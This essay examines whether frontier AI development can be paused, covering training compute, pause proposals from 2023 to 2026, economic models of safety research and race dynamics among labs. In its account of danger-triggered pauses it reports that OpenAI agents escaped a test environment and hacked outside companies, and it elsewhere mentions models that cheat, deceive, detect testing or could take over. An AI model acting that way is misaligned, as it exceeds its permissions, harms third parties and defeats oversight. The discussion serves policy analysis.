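# Pausing frontier AI in a market economy: whether it can be done and what institutions it would need

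## What a pause on frontier AI means

A pause on frontier AI means stopping work that makes the most capable general-purpose AI models more capable, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop this work for six months, but no leading company did. By the end of 2026, the heads of several of those leading companies were asking governments to slow the companies down.

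A handful of private companies build frontier AI in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Chinese companies trail them. A pause would therefore need a rule that binds every frontier company, an authority with the power to enforce it, a way to check compliance, and eventually an arrangement between rival states. By early December 2026, no government had ordered a pause.

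### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To make one, a company needs chips, data and algorithms. The chips are specialised processors that do simple arithmetic in parallel, with tens of thousands of them in one data centre. The data are mostly text, code and images, which software cuts into units called tokens, each about as long as a short word. The algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting its parameters.

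The parameters start out random. In the first stage, pre-training, the network guesses the next token in a stretch of text, the software measures how wrong the guess was, and the procedure nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. This happens over trillions of tokens. As a rule of thumb the arithmetic comes to

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the size of the training run in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip). Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. It needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take some 475 years over it, and 10,000 such chips about 17 days. The largest real runs are bigger than this.

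Pre-training produces a network that continues text well but follows instructions badly, so the company trains it further. Some of this later training uses examples of good answers. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task such as a programming problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure makes the successful ones more likely. Most reasoning and agent skills come from this stage. Much of its computation consists of running the model, which makes training harder to distinguish from use.

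Inference means running a model that has already been trained. It takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the invented model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one part in thirty billion of its training run. The total across all customers is large, and the same chips can be used for training or inference. Companies earn their money from inference, and a pause on training can let it continue. For example, one option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies use all their compute on inference for outside customers, which leaves none for training.

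Inference inside a company raises a separate problem, because the company can use its current model to build the next one. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rule that stopped training runs but not internal inference would let a company stockpile better algorithms to use when the rule ended.

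Most proposals target compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and hard to count. Chips are physical objects that few firms can make, and a data centre big enough for a frontier training run draws as much power as a town. Compute is also measurable, so a law can set a training threshold in FLOP and forbid or license any run above it. But algorithms improve, so a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold gradually allows more capable models than its drafters intended.

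### Four proposals under one name

Campaigners, companies and journalists have used "pause" for arrangements that differ a good deal in what they would stop.

| | Training stronger models | Inference on existing models | Research | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop of fixed length | Stops until a date | Continues | Safety research continues; capability research continues unless the rule names it | Existing models stay on the market; finished but unreleased ones may still come out unless the rule names them |
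| Stop on a danger sign | Continues until a test finds a dangerous ability, then stops | Continues, except perhaps for the model that failed | Work on the dangerous ability stops; work on safeguards continues | The model that failed stays back |
| Slower pace | Continues, with waits, checks or limits | Continues for customers; use in building the next model may have to wait | Continues | Waits for tests |
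| Prohibition until conditions hold | Stops above a stated level of ability, with no end date | Continues | Continues below that level | Nothing above that level comes out |

The best-known call for a fixed pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Other AI development could continue, including work to make existing systems more accurate and robust.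 The letter does not define how to measure whether a system is more powerful than GPT-4, but the institute later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy.

When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later, it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, and the count has since reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged, the text got onto social media before its planned release and somebody added false names.

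Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time; the model came out in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sufficiently intelligent misaligned AI to kill everyone, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite stop. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and others complained that the letter fed science-fiction fears and drew attention away from present harms. After the letter, the companies continued to build larger data centres.

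A pause triggered by a danger sign has no set date. Developers test each new model for abilities such as hacking or copying itself to other machines, and they stop if it passes an agreed threshold. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out such a scheme for frontier developers. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample is small, and it is easy to agree with that statement without defining "sufficiently", so the survey is evidence of support for the principle but gives little indication of where anyone would set the threshold. OpenAI has since done something similar on its own. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman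 then said on a podcast that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved, Semafor reported.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a new, one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 people had signed it at its release, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, later put the number above 50,000, and it now stands at 134,015. The first signatories were an unusual mix that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry.

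The institute published a poll with the statement. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from the second figure that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, since the remainder includes people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under rules. The statement also does not specify how close to superintelligence a company may come. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and a developer could train several more generations of models while denying that any of them is meant to reach that level. Russell,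 who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The word "pacing" came into general use in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow down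 if it ever becomes necessary.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the text. By a first-day tally using rough staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The great majority of staff did not sign, but the most senior researchers are heavily represented. The modest request probably helped, because people could sign without agreeing that the time to slow down had come, which Mowshowitz thinks the drafters intended.

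On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Amodei argued that the time had come for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. His plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would let such evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and it committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, there would be coordination with authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify it. Amodei also wrote that the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time, because the models were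 too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones.

Musk and Altman publicly agreed with him within hours, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk had signed the 2023 letter, but his company was absent from the July one. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. No law had followed by the start of December.

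### Who wants what

**Stop.** The signatories of the 2025 statement belong here, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has drafted an international agreement to halt the work. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, said the employees' letter was "softpedaling" the danger. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that combines two kinds of pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that could plan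 and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

**Slowing down** frontier AI is a position that Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all taken in public. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws write that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and policy scenarios, has proposed rules for the United States and, in its Plan A, for an international deal. Supporters of slowing down differ on what it should involve. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that includes a waiting period before a new model may be used to help build the next one. The same day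 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards work before crossing each further threshold. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sets the two proposals side by side. Amodei's waiting period is a form of pacing, while Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to stopping when a danger sign appears.

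**Regulate without slowing.** A testing regime can hold back a particular model without slowing training. Several of the same people supported this approach in July. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight to test models before release, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that everyone at the frontier agreed on third-party testing. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, also belongs in this group, as he says there is "no path forward without regulation". The Trump administration resists anything like a drug regulator for AI, but fears about cyberattacks pushed it into improvised controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

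**Some industry leaders and officials want to press on.** Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the July letter, which his own chief scientist had signed, and argued that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wants more openly downloadable models to help American developers and defenders against cyberattacks. He got Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models, so signing it does not imply opposition to pacing. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, regards Amodei's plan as an attempt to write rules that only giant companies can afford to follow. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for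 the government. Amodei gave a partial answer in his November essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and put off pre-training its next model by six weeks.

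## What the time would be for

Anthropic put off its next pre-training run by six weeks, the 2023 letter called for six months, and Yudkowsky wants a stop with no end date. The right length depends on what people would do with the time. Supporters of a pause want to use it to work on at least four problems.

Supporters of a pause most often mention alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Much of this work is experimental. Researchers train a model, test whether it cheats or deceives, look inside the network for the computation that produced its behaviour, change something and test again. Small models are good enough for some of this. But a method that works on a weak model may fail on one that can tell it is being tested, so researchers eventually need strong models. Theoretical work, such as defining what it would mean for a system to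 accept correction, can continue without strong models.

A pause would also give researchers time to study the moral status of the AI systems themselves. Nobody knows whether these systems have, or will come to have, experiences or interests that matter morally. Experiments can help a little, for instance by checking whether a model's reports about its own states match anything measurable inside it. But philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence, and building a stronger model does not settle that. Mistakes matter more as use grows, because a company can run millions of copies of a system and would repeat any mistake in every copy.

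Even a perfectly aligned system does what somebody wants, so alignment doesn't settle who holds power afterwards. In a 2023 online debate about pausing, Quintin Pope argued that the biggest threat from AI is centralised power, because AI lets dictators and corporations turn money and political power into intelligence and gives them servants more loyal than humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of the debate, adds that Pope would oppose rules that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safe companies. A badly drafted pause could do that. Deciding who should control such systems is a matter of law and politics, and doesn't require experiments on strong models. The last problem, what a good long-term future would be, doesn't require them either, because it is almost entirely a matter for reflection.

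*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that very fast AI progress would bring, raises an objection to its own case for early preparation, which is that most of this work can wait. If superintelligence turns out catastrophically misaligned, the other problems hardly matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve them, so only alignment needs work now. The argument is fairly good for questions about the long-term future, where people can replace today's conclusions with better ones later, provided nobody has made an irreversible choice in the meantime. It is weaker for moral status, because any harm would begin with the systems that companies run before superintelligence arrives. It fails for the distribution of power, because somebody will already control a superintelligence by the time it can advise on who should control it.

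### Centuries, decades or months

Moral philosophers give the most ambitious answer to how much time people need. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level and keep it there, then work out what kind of future it wants in a "long reflection", and finally pursue that future. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill notes that a person sensibly spends a few minutes deciding how to spend an evening and months choosing a career. He reasons that a civilisation that might last millions of years could therefore spend centuries thinking before it does anything it cannot undo, such as locking in one set of values or settling other star systems.

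Neither Ord nor MacAskill is describing a pause on AI when he writes about a long reflection. Ord puts safety first and the reflection second. He expects ordinary life to continue during the reflection, and he does not ask people to finish ethics before they act. MacAskill doubts that a long reflection will ever happen. He treats it as an ideal to approximate, mainly by keeping options open and letting societies try different ways of living. The idea does support giving the most time to irreversible choices, and building superintelligence may be one of them. But a pause of a year or two would not settle any large ethical question, and at best would stop one company or government from settling one by accident.

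MIRI estimates that alignment alone would take decades. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in Time magazine in March 2023 that AI research had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to the systems of that day, and that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could very reasonably take at least half as long. Scientists normally learn by failing and trying again, but in his view the first serious failure with a superhuman system would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it. His 2025 book with Soares calls for a treaty of unlimited duration. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would help prepare for it.

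The thirty-year figure is more an analogy than an estimate. For much of those 60 years, AI research had small budgets and slow computers, so its pace is a poor guide to how fast a well-funded safety effort could go when it can study today's models and use them to help with the research. It is also hard to see what evidence, short of success, would show that the work was half done.

### How fast safety knowledge grows

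Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put the case for a pause into equations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows an AI company from the point where its AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this run-up takes 18 months. The danger in question is an irreversible loss of human control, and the core equation is

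danger per month = (danger of having the model + danger of advancing it) × e^(−S)

Having a model poses a danger every month, because a model in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time. Advancing it poses a second danger, because training produces a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This danger depends on how much capability increases. The stock of safety knowledge that researchers have built up, S, reduces both dangers by the same factor, and adding about 0.69 to S halves them. During a pause, the danger of advancing the model drops to zero, and the danger of having it falls as S grows. The added knowledge continues to reduce both dangers after development resumes.

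In Gan's scenario, knowledge (S) grows by 0.086 a month. After twelve months it has grown by 1.03, which reduces the danger at any given level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been (e^(−1.03) ≈ 0.36). After twenty-four months it has grown by 2.06, and the danger is down to about 13%. The results are quite different if knowledge grows at other rates.

| Growth of S per month | Danger left after 12 months | Danger left after 24 months |
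|---|---|---|
| 0.186 (research compute moves to safety work) | 11% | 1% |
| 0.086 (Gan's scenario) | 36% | 13% |
| 0.043 (half of that) | 60% | 36% |
| 0.0215 (a quarter) | 77% | 60% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Under Gan's assumptions, the half-speed row also applies to the AI Futures Project's option of sending all compute to customers, because safety researchers would then have none of their own. The top row applies if the company gives them the compute freed from capability research. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, so the returns diminish. Giving safety research all of a company's compute, twenty times its usual share, would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

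Gan derived the growth rate of 0.086, which nobody has measured, from two judgments by the AI Futures Project: a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and about a 40% chance if outside assessors hold each company to a limit on risk. Gan treated the second case as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start and solved for the growth rate that would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The equation is not evidence that a one-year pause would cut the risk to 40%, because the 40% was an input.

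It does show how much depends on how fast knowledge grows. If the full-speed risk stays at 75% and knowledge grows half as fast, a year's pause leaves a risk of about 57%. At a quarter of the rate, it leaves 67%. If safety research achieves nothing, the pause slightly raises the risk, since it adds a year of living with the model and no protection. The 75% is also open to dispute. Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If the risk started at 10%, a year's pause at the assumed growth rate would leave about 4%.

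Much of the disagreement over whether a pause should last months or decades can be expressed as a disagreement about how fast safety knowledge grows. To keep the final model in the scenario under a fixed monthly limit on danger, safety knowledge has to cut its danger by a factor of 57. With all compute in safety research and the assumed rate of learning, that takes a little over 17 months. If it took Yudkowsky's thirty years, knowledge would be growing at about a twentieth of the assumed rate. David Manheim, who favoured a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, came away convinced that the disagreement was mostly about predictions and little about values.

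The equation leaves out part of MIRI's worry. In Gan's baseline, what researchers learn from weaker models protects them fully against stronger ones, and each month of work removes its share of the danger. Yudkowsky expects methods that look sound on weaker systems to break at the point where failure is fatal. If he is right, S could seem to grow for years and be worth nothing when it was needed.

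### What waiting costs

A pause delays the benefits of AI even when researchers use the time well. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a simple version of this tradeoff. Society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone, and it must decide how long to leave the AI on. In his model, society should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 1%, that ratio is ten. A year of life in the United States today is worth about six years of consumption, so society should keep the AI running until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten.

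How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of being richer. If they tire slowly (economists call this logarithmic utility), it takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), about one in three. If they tire faster, with a standard measure of risk aversion set at two instead of one, society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio drops to five, already below six, and the best choice is to switch the AI off at once. Jones describes both risk figures as completely made up. Because doubling one of them changes the answer from forty years of use to none, the calculation can't guide policy until somebody can estimate the risk to within a factor of two.

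In this version nobody can make the AI any safer, so a pause has no benefit. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. In most of Houlden's cases, the pause does more harm than good because it postpones the growth. It helps only when people go on valuing extra consumption and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gain is at most 3.27% of the value of the future. The larger cut reduces the risk by 10% in six months, whereas Gan's rate would reduce it by 40%. Here too, the economists' results differ mainly because they assume different speeds for safety research.

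Jones found one exception to the caution of risk-averse people. A large gain in lifespan can justify a large risk, because extra years are in the same units as the lives at stake. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the dangers of AI widely known, bases an argument on this. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then gives them more expected years than never launching it if 1,400 × (1 − x) is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%.

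The 97% is the break-even point of an all-or-nothing choice in which every year of life counts the same, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. The more useful calculation lets people wait while safety improves. If the risk at the start is p and safety work reduces it at rate r a year, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate now and m₁ = 1/1,400 the death rate after success. If the logarithm is negative, the best delay is zero. Roughly speaking, waiting pays as long as another year takes more off the catastrophe risk than the 2.5% chance of dying in that year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year. The best delay is then about eight months. If it falls by only a hundredth a year, people should launch immediately, because they would die waiting for very little.

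Putting Gan's assumed rate, about 1.03 a year, into the same formula gives a best delay of nearly three and a half years if the starting risk is 75%, and about 17 months if it is 10%. The comparison is rough because Bostrom assumes a single launch, while Gan spreads the danger over many months. Still, someone who cares only about people alive today, and who thinks safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, should want a pause far longer than Anthropic's six weeks.

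The choice of whom to count matters as much as the arithmetic. About 170,000 people die every day, and a delay harms the old and the sick most, so by Bostrom's reckoning they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy should. His calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that when they are included, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. A note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that important factors are missing. The moral status of digital minds is among the topics the paper sets aside. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls such a position abhorrent under present circumstances. His reading fits what Bostrom says about the years before superintelligence becomes possible, but it fits less well for the period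 just after, when Bostrom often favours a pause.

### Early time and late time

Opponents of a pause often say that safety researchers need frontier models to study. Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing in the 2023 debate, thought alignment research done before there were interesting AIs was worse than nothing because it fostered dead-end ideas that still confuse the field. She gave Bostrom's 2014 book as an example. Daniel Filan replied that the book got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the long exchange that followed is that Bostrom's theory was useful but most of the practical guesses now look outdated. On that evidence, Belrose was largely right that people can learn only so much without models, though "worse than nothing" goes too far.

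But under most proposals, researchers could go on studying every model that exists when the pause begins, including unreleased ones, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4. Amodei cites this difference in capability to explain why he rejected a pause in 2023 but wants a slowdown now. The remaining objection is that some failures will appear only in models stronger than any that exist when the pause starts, so more time with weaker ones will not reveal them. Belrose's side sees this as a reason to keep building, while MIRI sees it as a reason not to, because researchers would first encounter such a failure in a system that might be able to act on it.

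Bostrom makes a more precise objection, which is that time is valuable but people should save it for later. He divides safety research into phases. Progress is moderate until a system capable of full deployment exists. Researchers can then study the system itself and use its help, and Bostrom expects a "safety windfall": weeks or months of very rapid gains, then perhaps a year of fast ones. After that, he expects progress to return to its old pace for several years and eventually almost stop. He therefore favors going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause of months or a few years does the most good just after the system becomes available, and in some of his scenarios it is even better to speed up beforehand to reach the windfall sooner.

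Participants in the 2023 debate had a similar plan, which Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause. The leading country would stop just before dangerous AI arrives and use nearly all of its lead over its rivals for safety work. But perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is, and a country that misjudges either may get no pause at all. If it stops too early, Bostrom expects people who think the first pause was pointless to be less willing to accept a second.

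Gan tested a twelve-month pause starting at different dates in the 18-month run-up, with the freed research compute going to safety work. If knowledge grows at a constant rate and keeps its value, the best time to start is the very beginning, and the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. The best start date does not change if safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and it makes no real difference if half of what researchers know becomes obsolete along the way. If both happen, the best start moves to month nine, and a pause then lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for one at the beginning.

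Waiting nine months gains only three points, and waiting too long loses much more. Three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest. With the constant growth rate, a pause that starts after about month 17 raises the risk, because the company already has a very dangerous model by then and little future danger is left to reduce. Anyone unsure of the best date should therefore pause too early rather than too late. This result depends on the speed of the run-up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a companion paper on agreements between rival states, repeats the exercise for a leading country that pauses alone while a rival continues. If the run-up takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time for that country to start its pause moves from the first day to month 15.

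These results conflict with Bostrom's less than they seem to. Gan's equations start in the month when AI has fully automated software engineering, so they do not cover a pause years earlier, when there is little to learn from the models. A person could accept both and conclude that 2023 was too early for a pause and that the last few months before superintelligence are too late. If the leading companies are right that they may be close to automating AI research, a pause that is early in Gan's sense would begin about now.

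People can think about moral status, the control of powerful systems and the long-term future as well now as in a year, and they can start without a pause. More time helps only if someone uses it, and so far proposals for a pause cover what companies should stop in much more detail than who would do this thinking.

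## Why competing firms do not stop on their own

Nobody gets extra time for this work unless the companies slow down. In September, the heads of several of the largest companies said they should slow down, and no law requires any of them to train a stronger model. Two features of the market explain why they have mostly carried on.

A company bears only part of the harm its model could do. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river. Suppose (the figures are invented) that releasing a model early earns a company $50 billion and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, four times the gain, so society would be better off if the company waited. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. Its shareholders can therefore expect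 to gain from early release even if every victim sues and wins, and if the accident kills everyone, there will be no one left to sue. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can weigh that warning against the profit they expect, but most of the people at risk will get no share of that profit.

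A company that stops alone also falls behind its competitors. Customers move to a rival's better model, researchers who want to work at the frontier leave, and investors back whoever is ahead. *Coordinated Pausing* cites Google as an example of commercial pressure on safety, because after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Stopping alone may also do very little to reduce the danger, because it comes from whichever company is in front. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

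How hard it is to get companies to pause depends on what each would do if it were sure that the others had stopped. If it would still rather continue, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties will hold them to a pause. If it would rather stop too, they are in an assurance game, and good evidence that everyone has stopped may be enough. Anthropic claims to be in an assurance game, but a company has reason to claim this whether or not it is true. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors, and so conclude that it ought to keep going.

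### A model of the race

The best-known model of this competition comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

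A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

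Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same caution, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams go on cutting corners until the gain equals the cost:

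(s × e) / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n)

with s never higher than 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a caution of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance is 80%. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win in any case, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's ability. The ablest team wins, and for a given e, its caution depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's caution is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by being less cautious by Δ, and the runner-up's AI would then work with probability s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s to the runner-up. Overtaking is better for it only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly Δ/e. When e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 takes half of all possible precautions. With a lead of 0.1 it takes only a tenth,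 and the chance of disaster is 90%. More rivals mean a smaller lead. When µ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

Filling in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ at 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Abilities unknown, e = 1 | Abilities known, e = 1 | Abilities unknown, e = 0.5 | Abilities known, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
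| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

In the model, teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, a result that surprised the modellers. Frontier companies publish their test scores, which puts them closer to the dangerous case, where teams know each other's positions. Extra teams increase the danger except when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal. In that case extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others.

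The percentages follow from the choice of µ and e and are not forecasts for real companies. The model has one race and one winner, and nobody learns from small accidents. Real companies have shared the market for years, so coming second in one round does not ruin them, which suggests a lower e. The value of e also depends on who is deciding. A rival's total victory and a catastrophe may look equally bad on a company's balance sheet, but its staff would much prefer losing the race to dying in a catastrophe.

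### Can safety be a selling point?

The model treats caution purely as a disadvantage, which Amodei (2026) disputes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic started a "Race to the Top", in which it publishes safety techniques that others can copy and its reputation helps it hire. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

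In the race model, a cautious company would then get back some of the speed it gives up. If recruits and customers make up half the loss, the score becomes c − s/2, and the equilibrium level of caution doubles. In the case with unknown abilities and e at 1, two teams would then take every precaution, but five would still face a 60% chance of disaster. For five teams to take every precaution, recruits and customers would have to make up four fifths of the lost speed.

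Amodei's evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he does not name the practices that spread. One recent case that fits is that six companies signed a text calling for external auditors or evaluators seventeen days after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators. But the signing also followed a summer in which several companies' models had hacked outsiders, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure. An auditor also costs far less than an idle data centre. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy contains a tension, because it works best for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In his new essay he proposes legislation, which suggests he does not think setting an example is enough.

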